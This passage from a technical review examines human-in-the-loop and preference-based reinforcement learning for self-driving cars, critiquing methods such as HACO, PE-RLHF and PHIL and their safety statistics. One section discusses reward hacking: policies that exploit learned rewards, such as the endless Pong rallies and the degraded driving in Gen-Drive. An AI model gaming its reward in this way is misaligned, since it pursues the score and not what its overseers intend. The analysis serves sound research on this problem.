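People compared paths only to evaluate the result. Five professional annotators viewed 199 clips and judged whether the fine-tuned or the original model's path better fitted the aggressive style, without knowing which model had produced which path. They rated the fine-tuned model's path better or equally good in 75 per cent of cases, compared with 65 per cent for a version fine-tuned by imitation alone. Because ties count as successes, a model identical to the original would score 100 per cent. The annotators preferred the original about a quarter of the time, even though the team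 had picked clips in which it clearly departed from the intended style.

The comparison didn't cover safety. In one example, the original model stays behind people on the road, while the fine-tuned one passes them by moving into the opposite lane, where a vehicle is approaching. Li, Ren and colleagues count this as more aggressive and more efficient. Their strong result on NavSim, a benchmark that penalises collisions, doesn't compare the model before and after this fine-tuning.

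Two papers also concentrate on style. In *Drive My Way* (2026), people watched short clips of driving under conservative, neutral and aggressive instructions, and judged whether the car's behaviour matched each instruction. The method did better than two earlier systems in four types of scene. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) learned rewards from comparisons in the racing game Gran Turismo 7. For fast driving, it used 1,429 comparisons in which the shorter lap time won, so no human judgement was needed. For style, it used 118 pairs ranked from aggressive to timid. The researchers chose which aggressive policies to evaluate by looking for those with the most collisions, so learning a preference does not necessarily make a car safer.

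### Drivers' satisfaction in a moving simulator

In *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, Schwager, Anastasio and colleagues (2026) taught the driving software from drivers' takeovers and used ratings to judge the outcome. When a driver pressed a pedal or changed the set speed, the software treated this as implicit feedback and adjusted the car's speed at that place on the next trip. The software controlled only speed. The 43 participants, all regular users of driver assistance, repeatedly drove the same 4.5 km of country road in a simulator with a real cockpit on a moving platform.

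The software adjusts pedal corrections because people react late and then overreact. It extends the correction backwards by half its length, up to three seconds, and averages the driver's speed with its own. If a driver accelerates between the 500-metre and 600-metre marks, the software starts the change at about 450 metres on the next trip. Where it would have driven at 70 km/h and the driver reached 80, it now drives at about 75. If that still feels slow, the driver can press the pedal again.

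General satisfaction, rated from 1 to 5, rose from 3.69 with the fixed system to 4.27 with the learning one, and 40 of the 43 participants preferred the learning system's speeds. Corrections were active for 55 per cent of driving time with the fixed system and 23 per cent with the learning one, partly because the fixed system discarded a driver's chosen speed after every trip. All participants tried the fixed system first, so practice may have contributed to the higher ratings.

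Schwager and colleagues did not measure safety, and satisfaction is a poor measure of it. The fixed system always obeyed the speed limit, while the learning system could exceed it if the driver had done so before. The learning system also learned accidental pedal presses, which participants found irritating to undo.

### What a rating and a takeover convey

Some participants gave the fixed system the higher overall rating even though they preferred the other system's speeds. They disliked not knowing why the car had changed its behaviour, which they could not have expressed by pressing a pedal. Ratings can also cover qualities that build up over a whole drive, such as how often the car brakes without an obvious reason, even when no single instance is bad enough to make anyone take over.

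A rater has to watch long enough to notice problems. Christiano and colleagues found that the reward model learned more per comparison from longer clips, but less per frame. A two-second clip may show a harsh stop but not that it was the tenth in five minutes. The driver of a whole trip would notice that, but a single score for the trip covers several thousand actions.

A takeover provides far more detail about one moment than a comparison does. At ten steps a second, two seconds of human driving supply 20 examples of steering and braking, although neighbouring examples are much alike. Christiano and colleagues' raters took three to five seconds on average to make a comparison, which supplied one choice. The survey *Reinforcement learning with human advice* (2020) points out that a correction also saves the learner much of the search for the right action.

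People may take over because of personal preference as well as safety. Cai and colleagues told PPL's participants to intervene if the predicted path looked unsafe, illegal or different from what they wanted, and to teach their personal preferences once safety was under control. If someone steered further from a parked van, the record might not show which of these reasons they had. A rater can answer separate questions about safety and comfort, which makes the two easier to distinguish.

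Combining takeovers with clip comparisons isn't necessarily better. In Zhu and colleagues' highway test, adding the comparisons helped much less than asking how late each takeover had been.

### Learning without a guard

Peng and colleagues object to ratings in driving because the rater gives no real-time help, which they consider an "unbounded" risk. If the learner accelerates towards a queue of traffic, the rater can only mark the collision as bad afterwards. The amount of practice makes this worse, since the 4 million frames that the Enduro policy needed would take 111 hours in a real car at ten steps a second, with much of the bad driving at the start.

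The objection is much weaker in a simulator, where a crash wastes only computing time. Crashes can even be useful, because the reward model learns little about collisions if raters never see one.

The objection also applies when learning continues on the road. Myers and colleagues' method offers some protection because the car requests human feedback before it acts. But the method assumes an immediate answer, which they concede is difficult in city traffic. At 50 km/h, a car travels 42 to 69 metres in three to five seconds.

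### Exploiting the learned reward

Training in a simulator still carries the less obvious risk of reward hacking, which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) defines as the policy earning a high predicted reward without a correspondingly high true value. This can happen because the reward model only estimates what people want, and training searches for behaviour that scores highly under that estimate. If raters consistently prefer smooth driving, for example, and few of their clips show a car blocking a junction, the model may give a stationary car an excellent score because it never brakes or swerves sharply.

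Christiano and colleagues saw something like this in the table-tennis game Pong when they collected comparisons only at the start of training. The policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and kept the same rally going indefinitely. The raters had never judged behaviour like this. When people compared new clips throughout training, they could correct such errors as they appeared.

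*Gen-Drive* (Huang, Weng and colleagues, 2024) is a possible case from driving. The system generates several versions of the next five seconds of traffic, and a reward model chooses the best. The reward model learned from comparisons between pairs of versions. Automatic checks for collisions and leaving the road decided some pairs, and the AI model GPT-4o decided those the checks couldn't separate. The team collected 50 comparisons in each of 5,000 scenes, which would have taken a person about 280 hours at four seconds each. They then trained the generator on the learned reward and tested it in reconstructed traffic.

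| Fine-tuning steps | Overall score | Collision score | Progress score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.851 | 0.937 | 0.866 |
| 500 | 0.844 | 0.935 | 0.846 |
| 1,000 | 0.875 | 0.957 | 0.899 |
| 1,500 | 0.846 | 0.932 | 0.843 |
| 2,000 | 0.812 | 0.921 | 0.835 |

After 2,000 steps, the car drove worse than it had without fine-tuning. Huang, Weng and colleagues suggest that the policy may have exploited the reward model. This is plausible, but they don't report whether the learned reward kept rising while the driving got worse, which would be the clearest sign of exploitation. The dip at 500 steps suggests that some of the variation is noise.

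The labels may have contributed. In one example from the paper, GPT-4o's explanation favours a plan partly because its path curves more, which it describes as responsiveness to traffic. A reward model trained on many such answers could reward needless swerving.

Their remedy was to stop at 1,000 steps. Another remedy is to keep part of the original training objective, so that the policy can't move far from realistic driving in pursuit of reward. Cao, Ivanovic and colleagues (2023) did this in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback for Realistic Traffic Simulation*, with a model that controls all the simulated vehicles in a scene. Their annotators chose the most realistic of five versions of each scene, so they were judging the traffic rather than a learner's driving. In one test, fine-tuning reduced the share of vehicles that crashed or left the road from 27.1 to 5.4 per cent. But the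 reward model's accuracy became less stable with more training examples, possibly because it was overfitting, so the team used only 200 examples for the final version. Gen-Drive's scores fell even though it also kept an imitation term.

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) starts from a hand-written reward and uses comparisons to correct it where it leads the policy to behave badly. On benchmarks where reward hacking is likely, this worked substantially better than learning the whole reward from comparisons. For a car, the hand-written part could penalise collisions from the first step, while raters teach what is hard to put into a formula, such as when to give way.

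## Poor and inconsistent human teaching

HACO, PVP and most related methods treat whatever the mentor does during a takeover as correct. Even a skilled, attentive mentor reacts late, and mentors have four other faults that damage the training data in different ways.

- An unskilled mentor makes bad corrections. Someone who always brakes too late for a stationary van gives the learner a clear, consistent and wrong lesson.
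- A tired or distracted mentor gets worse during the session. Some corrections become careless and others never come, and the software counts each missed takeover as approval.
- One mentor may act differently in the same state, passing a cone on the left in one trip and on the right in the next.
- Several mentors may have different styles. One brakes for every merging car, and another speeds up to get ahead of it.

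A mentor may teach inconsistently without ever making a mistake, for example by passing a cone sometimes on the left and sometimes on the right. Filtering out bad actions doesn't help in this case, because both ways of passing the cone are good.

### Two good swerves and a collision

Suppose a mentor meets the same cone many times, steering at 0.4 (left) in half of the takeovers and at −0.4 (right) in the other half. A policy that imitates by minimising the squared error, as in IWR, has to choose one steering value $a$ for this state. Its average error is

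$$\tfrac12(a-0.4)^2+\tfrac12(a+0.4)^2=a^2+0.16,$$

which is lowest at $a=0$, straight into the cone. Hitting the cone has an error of 0.16, while either of the safe swerves has an error of 0.32. More recordings of the same kind won't change this. If the mentor goes left three times out of four, the best fit is 0.2, which is half as sharp as either swerve and may still clip the cone.

A policy that samples its steering from a single bell curve has the same problem. The curve that best fits these takeovers has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.4, so the policy is most likely to steer straight ahead.

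Methods with a critic are less affected when a mentor swerves left on some trips and right on others, because the critic scores each action separately. PVP can give both swerves a value of +1 and driving straight on a value of −1, and the policy can settle on either side. But if the learner is already going left and the mentor takes over to go right, PVP labels going left −1, even though the mentor chose it on other trips.

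With several mentors, the network could take the driver's identity as an input, so that it learns each style separately. That doesn't help when one mentor drives inconsistently. It may be simpler to agree on a rule before the session, such as always passing cones on the left if there is room.

### Amateur and professional mentors

HACO's results depend heavily on who teaches it. While developing PE-RLHF, a method that followed HAIM-DRL, Huang and colleagues trained HACO with live mentors, who were either professionals with at least 20 hours of practice in MetaDrive or amateurs with less than one hour. HACO had 166 safety violations during training with amateurs and 37 with professionals. Amateurs had to drive for 14,400 of the 30,000 steps, compared with 9,200 for professionals. The finished policy reached its destination in 75 per cent of test trips when amateurs had taught it and 82 per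 cent when professionals had.

The difference in training violations between the professionals and the amateurs has a $p$-value of about 0.1, given three runs per group and a standard deviation of 80 violations among the amateurs. The groups may also have differed in more than practice, since the paper describes the professionals as holding both Chinese and American passports (presumably meaning driving licences) and the amateurs only American ones.

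Wu and colleagues reached a more reassuring conclusion about Hug-DRL, that it improves training without requiring particular expertise or experience. They compared proficient with non-proficient participants, and qualified with unqualified ones. Their conclusion is plausible because Hug-DRL learns from a reward as well as from the mentor, and it stops imitating a correction that the critic values below the learner's own action. HACO does neither. Hug-DRL's mentors also had an easier job, since they only steered, while HACO's controlled the throttle and brake too. However, the study divided its 40 participants among several experiments, so it could have missed a moderate effect of skill.

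### Weighting corrections by their estimated advantage

*Prioritized Experience-based Reinforcement Learning with Human Guidance for Autonomous Driving* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2021) comes from the group that developed Hug-DRL but uses the critic's estimates differently. Its method, PHIL (prioritized human-in-the-loop reinforcement learning), uses them to change how often the learner trains on each correction.

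1. The software stores the mentor's steps and the learner's own steps in one buffer, and marks which are which.
2. Each step gets a priority equal to the size of the critic's error on that step, $|\delta|$, plus a tiny constant.
3. The mentor's steps get an additional $e^{Q(s,a_h)-Q(s,\mu(s))}$, where $\mu(s)$ is the learner's current action. The exponent is the estimated advantage of the mentor's action.
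4. The software draws steps for training with a probability that rises with their priority.
5. On the mentor's steps, the policy imitates the mentor. On its own steps, it follows the critic.

Suppose the critic assigns the learner's action a value of 0.5 in two states, with an error of 0.2 in both. In one state, the mentor made a good correction with a value of 1.5, so its priority is $0.2+e^{1}\approx2.92$. In the other, the mentor made a bad correction with a value of −0.5, so its priority is $0.2+e^{-1}\approx0.57$. If the chance of drawing a step is proportional to its priority, the learner trains on the good correction about five times as often. The software updates the priorities during training, so a correction that was useful early on can lose influence as the learner improves.

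PHIL still trains on bad corrections. One of the learner's own steps with the same error would have a priority of only 0.2, so PHIL samples even the bad correction almost three times as often. The policy then imitates it with the same fixed weight as a good one, whereas Hug-DRL would give it a weight of zero.

Wu and colleagues tested PHIL with good and poor guidance in two CARLA scenarios, a left turn across traffic and a congested motorway. They compared it with HI-RL and IA-RL, the two simpler methods from the Hug-DRL study. A network trained on real participants' corrections provided the guidance in place of a human. To make the guidance poor, they replaced a third of the network's demonstrations with random actions. They measured how far each finished policy drove before it crashed or completed the scenario, over 50 runs in each of six versions of the scenarios.

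| Method | How the policy uses corrections | Change in distance with poor guidance |
|---|---|---|
| IA-RL | imitates them with a fixed weight | −2.1% |
| PHIL | imitates them, with better ones drawn more often | about 0 |
| HI-RL | doesn't imitate them | +3.6% |

The order fits the idea that imitation makes a learner more vulnerable to bad teaching and that PHIL's weighting reduces the harm. But the effects are very small. A drop of 2.1 per cent is about 40 centimetres on the 21-metre left turn, and HI-RL's improvement suggests that much of the difference is noise.

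Random actions are also a mild form of bad teaching. If the correct steering is 0.4 and a third of the recorded actions are random values that average zero, the best fit under squared error is about 0.27, so the learner turns in the right direction but too little. But if a mentor always turns in too late, the errors don't cancel out, and a learner that imitates closely will copy the habit.

### What people actually do during takeovers

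*Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) measured the quality of live takeovers on simulated robot arms. Eight people with experience of remote robot control supervised an arm while it learned three tasks that involved picking up, placing or assembling objects. The study recorded 24 training runs with about 200,000 steps, of which the people controlled about 40,000.

The researchers scored human actions against a reference policy, which they trained for each task by reinforcement learning. They used the policy's value function to estimate how many steps the arm would need to finish after the human's action, and divided this by the number it would need after the reference policy's action. A score of 1 is perfect, and higher scores are worse. Ordinary demonstrations averaged 1.91 and takeovers averaged 3.16.

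In 30 per cent of the takeovers, the arm ended up further from completing the task than when the takeover began. The human's action had a higher estimated value than the learner's in only 52 to 70 per cent of corrections, depending on the participant. By this measure, a method that always ranks the human's action above the learner's would be wrong in 30 to 48 per cent of them.

These scores may understate how well the participants did. The value function came from a policy with its own way of solving each task, so its estimates may be poor for a grasp that the policy never used. Teegavarapu and colleagues also found that people and finished policies often preferred different actions in the same state, although both succeeded in roughly 70 to 80 per cent of attempts. They think people and policies were following different strategies, such as grasping an object from the left or the right. A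 person who takes over halfway through the learner's plan may therefore start a different one, which is the same problem as with the two swerves.

The figure of 3.16 doesn't apply to driving. Participants moved the arm with a 3D mouse, which is much less familiar to most people than a steering wheel. The score also counts time to completion, so a driver who waited behind a cyclist would get a bad score for sensible driving. The general finding probably still applies to cars, because a driver who takes over must recover at short notice from a situation they didn't create.

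The study also gives some reason to doubt results from simulated humans. Four live participants each trained six algorithms on two tasks, and Teegavarapu and colleagues then repeated the comparison with three kinds of simulated human. The version that took over when the arm had stopped making progress produced the same ranking as the live participants. A version that reacted to single bad actions changed the ranking in HG-DAgger's favour. The simulated expert in AIM's driving experiments also reacted to single actions, so the rankings in those experiments might change with live participants too.

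Q-OIL gives the learner a small bonus reward for the steps that a human controls. With an ordinary critic, this bonus would spread back to the mistakes that caused the takeover, a problem that HACO addresses with its takeover cost. Q-OIL prevents this by using two critics. The first learns only the task reward. The second adds the bonus but takes its estimates of later steps from the first, so the bonus can't spread to earlier steps.

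Most methods in the study, including HG-DAgger, learned well when the simulated human teachers succeeded in every attempt. Q-OIL's lead was largest with weaker teachers. Methods that copy their teachers closely seem to need good teachers, at least on these robot tasks.

### Learning only from the start of a takeover

If the mentor's actions are unreliable, the learner could ignore them and learn only from the fact that the mentor took over. *RLIF* (Luo et al., 2024) does this with ordinary reinforcement learning, giving a reward of −1 to the learner's step just before a takeover and 0 to every other step. The critic then carries the penalty back to earlier actions.

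The buffer keeps the mentor's steps but does not label them as correct. If the mentor takes over before a cone and then swerves clumsily, the learner can find a smoother way round that never prompts the mentor to take over. It can therefore learn to drive better than a mentor who recognises danger but handles the car badly.

PHIL also penalises the learner only at the start of a takeover, but it applies the penalty to the first step under human control. The penalty is 10 points, the same as for a crash, so a nervous mentor who takes over without good reason can considerably harm the learner's training.

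RLIF depends entirely on when the mentor takes over. If the mentor misses a dangerous manoeuvre, it receives a perfect score. Without any other reward, the car may also learn to stand still, as it did in HACO's ablation with a fixed penalty. In the robot study, people tended to take over after several steps without progress, so the learner's action just before a takeover was hardly worse than its actions elsewhere. RLIF may therefore penalise an ordinary action first and need many takeovers to find the real mistake. With live participants on the two simulated robot tasks, it didn't learn successfully within the 8,000 or 12,000 steps allowed.

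### Trusting the teacher only where the estimates support it

A gate that compares actions gives control to the teacher whenever the learner does something different. Xue, Peng and colleagues (2023), in *Guarded Policy Optimization with Imperfect Online Demonstrations*, make the gate compare the expected consequences instead. The teacher takes over only if

$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_h}\bigl[Q(s,a)\bigr]-\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_n}\bigl[Q(s,a)\bigr]>\varepsilon,$$

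where $\pi_h$ is the teacher, $\pi_n$ is the learner and $\varepsilon$ is a tolerance.

Suppose the teacher would wait behind a cyclist, which has a value of 5.0, and the learner wants to overtake with plenty of room, which has a value of 5.2. The actions differ, but the learner keeps control because its action has the higher value. If it tries to squeeze past instead, which has a value of 2.0, the teacher takes over. The learner can therefore do better than an overcautious teacher and still get help when it needs it.

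The teacher in this work is a trained network, which can propose an action at every step. A human mentor who isn't steering provides no action to compare, so the rule can't determine when the mentor should take over. It can only check the mentor's actions after a takeover.

SafeHIL-RL, described by Wenhui Huang and colleagues in *Safety-Aware Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning with Shared Control for Autonomous Driving* (2024), uses a potential field, rather than learned values, to judge the mentor. The field is like a map on which other vehicles and the road's edges are hills, so a car that is climbing is getting closer to danger. The software uses the field to assess the danger during a takeover and shares control between the mentor and the policy based on that assessment. The mentor guides the car continuously early in training and intermittently later.

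A formula that estimates danger works from the start of training, before a critic has learned anything, but it covers only the hazards its designers programmed into it.

### PE-RLHF

PE-RLHF, short for physics-enhanced reinforcement learning with human feedback, gives the learner a second teacher that never gets tired. This teacher combines the Intelligent Driver Model, which HAIM-DRL used to predict the traffic behind the car, with a lane-changing rule called MOBIL. The rule adds the acceleration the car would gain by changing lanes to a tenth of what the drivers behind would gain or lose. If the car would gain 0.5 m/s², the driver behind in the new lane would lose 1.0, and the driver behind in the old lane would gain 0.2, the total is

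$$0.5+0.1\,(-1.0+0.2)=0.42.$$

This exceeds the threshold of 0.2, so the car changes lanes. Training proceeds as follows.

1. A mentor drives for about 10,000 steps. The software trains several value networks on this driving, each starting from different random weights.
2. The learner drives, and the mentor takes over when necessary.
3. During a takeover, the software calculates what the rule-based model would do.
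4. It executes the mentor's action if the networks' average value for it is at least 0.5 higher than for the rule-based action. Otherwise, it executes the rule-based action.
5. The learner trains with HACO's loss and takeover cost, using the executed action in place of the mentor's.

Huang and colleagues illustrate this with a roadblock. The mentor changes lanes to avoid it, and the software follows the mentor because that action has the higher value. The mentor then drifts towards the edge of the road. The rule-based action now has the higher value, so the software takes it and keeps the car on the road.

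During a takeover, the car may not respond to the wheel at all, which may confuse the mentor. Kelly and colleagues observed that people steer differently when a car seems slow to respond.

Huang and colleagues call PE-RLHF reward-free, but their formula for training the value networks in step 1 includes a reward. Although the policy doesn't learn from that reward directly, the reward affects which teacher it learns from, so a flawed reward can still affect what the policy learns.

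Tests of the method used the same two groups of mentors as HACO and allowed mentors up to five errors, whereas HAIM-DRL allowed one. The last column is the average number of violations divided by the average distance driven.

| Method | Mentor | Steps the mentor drove | Violations in training | Success rate | Violations per test trip | Violations per km |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HACO | amateur | 14,400 | 166 | 0.75 | 1.88 | 12.6 |
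| HACO | professional | 9,200 | 37 | 0.82 | 1.45 | 8.3 |
| PE-RLHF | amateur | 8,800 | 35 | 0.83 | 0.77 | 4.4 |
| PE-RLHF | professional | 7,900 | 17 | 0.85 | 0.47 | 2.7 |
| Rule-based model alone | none | none | not reported | 0.31 | 0.49 | 4.5 |

PE-RLHF taught by amateurs did about as well in training as HACO taught by professionals, and had fewer collisions in the test. Success rates varied by 4 to 6 percentage points between runs, which is too much to tell which method succeeded more often when professionals taught both. Without the rule-based model, PE-RLHF's success rate was 73 per cent and its violations rose to 1.48 per trip, so the model appears to provide much of the benefit. Huang and colleagues ran this kind of ablation only once per setting.

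PE-RLHF's saving in human effort is doubtful. The table lists 7,900 steps of driving by the professionals, which is fewer than in the warm-up alone, so the count must exclude the warm-up. Including the warm-up, they drove for nearly 18,000 steps, about twice as many as in HACO.

The software accepted the professionals' actions in about 60 to 70 per cent of takeovers throughout training. For amateurs, the share started at a similar level but fell almost to zero by about step 25,000. Huang and colleagues suggest fatigue or inconsistency as the cause of the drop, which is possible, but they didn't measure either. Takeovers had also become rare by then, so the later figures are based on few decisions.

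### The claim that PE-RLHF can't do worse than the rules

Huang and colleagues claim that the learned policy will perform at least as well as the rule-based model, even if the human's teaching gets worse. Their theorem is about a hybrid driver that chooses between the two teachers:

$$J(\pi_{hybrid})=\max\bigl\{J(\pi_h),\,J(\pi_{rule})\bigr\}\geq J(\pi_{rule}),$$

where $J$ is the expected total reward. The proof assumes the following.

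- The software knows the true values of both actions in every state.
- The hybrid driver controls the car at every step. During training, it does so only in takeovers.
- The mentor always acts in the same way in the same state. A mentor who is getting tired does not.

Under these assumptions, the hybrid is at least as good as either teacher, but the equals sign is wrong because the hybrid can be better than both. Suppose a trip contains a cone and a traffic queue. The mentor has a 0.9 probability of getting past the cone and 0.8 of getting through the queue, so 72 per cent of trips succeed. The rule-based model's probabilities are 0.3 and 0.95, for a success rate of about 29 per cent. A hybrid that lets the mentor handle the cone and the model handle the queue succeeds in about 86 per cent of trips. The proof establishes only "at least as good", which is enough for the safety claim.

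The software also learns a different value from the one in the proof. Its networks estimate the outcome if the car takes one action and the warm-up mentor drives from then on. Suppose the rule-based model waits for a gap at a junction and the mentor pushes in. Waiting one step and then pushing in is no better than pushing in at once, so the networks don't rate the model's action higher. The software may therefore choose the mentor's action at every step and never learn that waiting several seconds would have been safer. Even perfect estimates of this kind don't guarantee that the hybrid is as good as the rule-based model.

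In practice, the estimates will also contain errors. The margin of 0.5 gives some protection, because the software can accept a worse human action only if the errors in the two estimates add up to at least 0.5. This can't happen if each estimate is wrong by less than 0.25. If each can be wrong by 0.5, one bad choice can reduce the return by up to 0.5. Repeated at every step with a discount of 0.99, such choices could reduce it by up to 50, the reward for about 50 metres of progress.

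The margin does not protect against undervaluing the mentor's action. Suppose a swerve round a cone is actually worth 2.0 and the rule-based action 1.0. If the networks undervalue the swerve by 0.6, its estimated advantage is only 0.4, and the software overrules the mentor. Relying on the rules is a poor choice here because the rule-based model often got stuck behind cones, roadblocks and broken-down vehicles. Averaging several networks reduces random errors, but all of them learned from the same 10,000 steps. If the mentor never drove near the verge in that time, every network must estimate the value of actions there without data.

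Finally, the theorem doesn't cover the learned policy. After training, the policy drives without either teacher, and it may have copied the hybrid imperfectly or reach states that the hybrid avoided. Experiments are therefore needed to test whether it does better than the rules.

In Huang and colleagues' tests, the human-taught policy earned a reward of 376 per trip with amateur teachers and 391 with professionals, compared with 206 for the rule-based model. But the policy taught by amateurs committed more violations per trip than the rule-based model, 0.77 compared with 0.49. Their violation rates per kilometre were about equal, because the rule-based car often stopped long before its destination. A guaranteed minimum reward therefore doesn't guarantee a limit on collisions, even if every assumption of the theorem holds.

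## Evidence on safety during and after training

A mentor can keep the car safe during training without making the finished policy safe. When HACO was trained without its takeover cost, for example, its policy kept driving off the road once nobody was there to stop it. A learner may also crash thousands of times in a simulator and drive well afterwards. Evaluations therefore need to count crashes during training separately from crashes in tests.

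The table shows safety during and after training for HACO, HAIM-DRL and some of the methods that the same two papers compared them with in MetaDrive. SAC and PPO learn from the simulator's reward without human supervision. In their reward-shaped versions, each collision also lowers the reward. The Lagrangian version of SAC adjusts the size of that deduction during training to keep collisions below a limit. The rates per 1,000 steps are calculated from the published totals, and the figures after ± are standard deviations.

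| Source | Method | Training steps | Violations in training | Per 1,000 steps | Violations per test trip | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | HACO | 30,000 | 30 | 1.0 | 0.79 ± 0.31 | 0.83 ± 0.04 |
| | SAC, reward-shaped | 1,000,000 | 2,760 | 2.8 | 0.73 ± 1.18 | 0.82 ± 0.18 |
| | SAC, Lagrangian | 1,000,000 | 1,840 | 1.8 | 0.72 ± 0.49 | 0.73 ± 0.29 |
| | PPO, reward-shaped | 1,000,000 | 24,340 | 24.3 | 3.41 ± 1.11 | 0.69 ± 0.08 |
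| | Human driver | none | none | none | 0.16 ± 0.61 | 0.98 |
| Huang and colleagues | HAIM-DRL | 30,000 | 30 | 1.0 | 0.76 ± 0.28 | 0.85 ± 0.03 |
| | HACO, new runs | 30,000 | 30 | 1.0 | 0.78 ± 0.85 | 0.83 ± 0.07 |
| | SAC, reward-shaped | 1,000,000 | 2,780 | 2.8 | 0.87 ± 1.47 | 0.83 ± 0.32 |
| | Human driver | none | none | none | 0.03 | 1.00 |

### Why HACO had so few crashes in training

Reward-shaped SAC had 92 times as many violations in training as HACO. It also trained for 33 times as many steps, so its rate per step was only 2.8 times as high. At that rate, SAC would have had about 83 violations in 30,000 steps, compared with HACO's 30. Most of the gap therefore comes from HACO's shorter training, and a much smaller part from the mentor making each step safer.

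HACO's shorter training can reasonably be counted as a safety benefit, because the total number of crashes during training matters for a real car, and the mentor's corrections allowed HACO to learn in 30,000 steps. However, a million steps overstates what the other methods needed. Huang and colleagues report that HAIM-DRL passed a test reward of 300 after 10,000 steps, while the reinforcement learning methods took about 200,000. At their average rates, that would mean about 10 violations for HAIM-DRL and 560 for SAC. The ratio falls from 92 to 56, which is still very large. This estimate is rough because a learner probably doesn't crash at the same rate throughout training.

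A person ready to take the wheel gives less protection per step than one might expect. HACO's mentor drove more than a quarter of the steps, so if every violation happened while the learner was driving, the learner's own rate was about 1.4 violations per 1,000 steps, half of SAC's. HACO's advantage over Lagrangian SAC, which is designed to limit collisions, is even smaller.

Results from two older takeover methods help to separate the mentor's effect on safety from the learning algorithm's. In Li and colleagues' experiments, HG-DAgger had 38 violations in 50,000 steps (0.8 per 1,000) and IWR had 77 (1.5 per 1,000). After training, HG-DAgger's policy reached its destination in only 4 per cent of test trips, so a mentor can evidently protect a learner that learns almost nothing. The violation rates may be too low, though, because both methods start from recorded human driving. In Huang and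 colleagues' repetition, the recordings seem to account for 30,000 of the 50,000 steps. If all the violations fell in the other 20,000, the rates there were 1.8 per 1,000 for HG-DAgger and 3.5 for IWR.

### The finished policies in tests

Once the mentor was gone, HACO's policy had slightly more violations per trip than reward-shaped SAC's, 0.79 against 0.73, and nearly the same success rate. The difference in violations is far too small to be meaningful given the standard deviations. The data would also fit a true difference of one violation per trip in either direction. The experiment therefore can't show either that human correction produced a safer policy than reinforcement learning or that the two policies were equally safe.

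SAC's standard deviation is larger than its mean, although no run can have fewer than zero violations, so its five runs must have been very uneven. For example, four runs with 0.2 violations per trip and one with 2.85 would give the published mean and standard deviation. In that case, four of SAC's policies would have been safer than HACO's average and one much less safe. HACO's runs were more alike, which helps a developer who can train only once. But in a simulator, a developer can train five policies, test them all and keep the best.

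HACO's policy had five times as many violations per trip as the human driver in its study, and HAIM-DRL's had 25 times as many as the driver in its own. The two policies had similar rates, 0.79 and 0.76, so most of the difference between the ratios comes from the human drivers. Human drivers in a third MetaDrive study, described below, had 0.39 violations per trip. How close a policy seems to come to human safety in MetaDrive therefore depends a great deal on which human and which scenes the researchers chose.

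The results do not show that HAIM-DRL was safer than HACO. It had 0.02 fewer violations per trip and a success rate 2 percentage points higher, but each method was run only three times, and the standard deviation for HACO was 0.85 violations. The penalty that HAIM-DRL adds discourages hard braking, so there was no strong reason to expect fewer collisions.

Huang and colleagues' results are also not fully independent of Li and colleagues' earlier paper, because some of the figures almost certainly come from it. Their figures for CPO, another reinforcement learning method with a limit on collisions, match the earlier paper's in every digit, including the standard deviations. The same is true of their PPO figures in CARLA.

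The new HACO runs averaged 30.05 violations in training, against 30.14 in the original. This may be luck, since totals varied by about 11 from run to run, and two independent sets of three runs would agree this closely only about once in a hundred attempts. Another entry gives Lagrangian SAC a success rate of 0.71 with a standard deviation of 0.79, which can't be right because five numbers between 0 and 1 can't have a standard deviation above about 0.55.

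### How much one mentor can show

Li and colleagues used one participant per experiment, and Huang and colleagues used a single experienced driver. Both teams ran their main method three times, the reinforcement learning methods five times, and HG-DAgger, IWR and the ablations once. The number of runs presumably differs because each run of HACO takes an hour of a person's attention, while SAC needs only computer time.

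Three sessions with one mentor show how much that person's results vary, but not how much mentors differ. The later tests of PE-RLHF suggest that differences between mentors matter more. In those tests, HACO had more than four times as many violations in training with amateurs as with professionals. The amateurs' rate was 5.5 per 1,000 steps, about twice the average for unsupervised SAC in the table. With either group, HACO's finished policies had roughly double the number of violations per trip found in the original tests.

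The single runs are even weaker evidence. HG-DAgger's success rate in MetaDrive was 4 per cent in both studies in the table, 5 per cent in the PVP study and 30 per cent in a later study with different scenes. Testing whether HACO is safer than HG-DAgger would require several mentors, each teaching both methods. The mathematical limit on failures in the HACO and HAIM-DRL papers can't replace that experiment, because it assumes a good mentor and applies only while that mentor is watching.

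### CARLA and the slow car

Li and colleagues also trained HACO in CARLA's Town 1 for 8,000 steps, which took ten minutes, and PPO for 500,000 steps. In Town 2, both policies reached their destination in only 35 per cent of trips, but HACO had needed about a sixtieth of the training steps and had 11.84 violations, compared with 80.84 for PPO.

The safety comparison is less fair. According to the paper, PPO's reward in CARLA depended on speed and on how much of the road the car completed. The paper mentions no penalty for collisions, which the reward-shaped methods had in MetaDrive. If there was none, collisions lowered PPO's reward only by slowing the car down. The results table also gives no standard deviations, so it's unclear whether the figures come from more than one run. Huang and colleagues later reported 12.14 violations for HACO and 11.25 for HAIM-DRL in the same test, with success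 rates of 35 and 38 per cent.

HACO's policy learned to drive slowly from its mentors, which Li and colleagues call a limitation. In MetaDrive it had no fewer violations per trip than SAC, which drove less cautiously, although slow driving should reduce collisions by giving a car more time to react. Either the slow driving didn't help, or it made up for other weaknesses.

The tables may also understate the safety of a slow car, because they show the number of collisions but not how hard the car hits. A car at half the speed has a quarter of the kinetic energy. If HACO's policy mostly hits cones at 20 km/h and SAC's hits them at 60 km/h, HACO's 0.79 violations would be much safer for a passenger than SAC's 0.73. Neither paper reports impact speeds.

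A policy can have few violations per trip because it barely drives, so this figure should be read alongside a measure of progress. The behavioural cloning policy in *From Learning to Mastery* is an extreme case. It had 0.12 violations per trip, compared with the human's 0.39, but it travelled very little and never reached a destination. Most of the reward in MetaDrive comes from progress along the road, so dividing violations by reward roughly corrects for this. Per 100 points of reward, the cloned policy had 0.20 violations and the human had 0.10.

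### Newer results with live mentors

*From Learning to Mastery* presents human-guided distributional soft actor-critic (H-DSAC), a distributional version of PVP. Two other recent methods are PVP4Real, which Peng and colleagues developed for mobile robots, and the online behaviour cloning in *Learning from Human Driving*. All three used live people, but none of the papers reports how many.

| Method | Live participants | Crashes in training | Evidence on the finished policy |
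|---|---|---|---|
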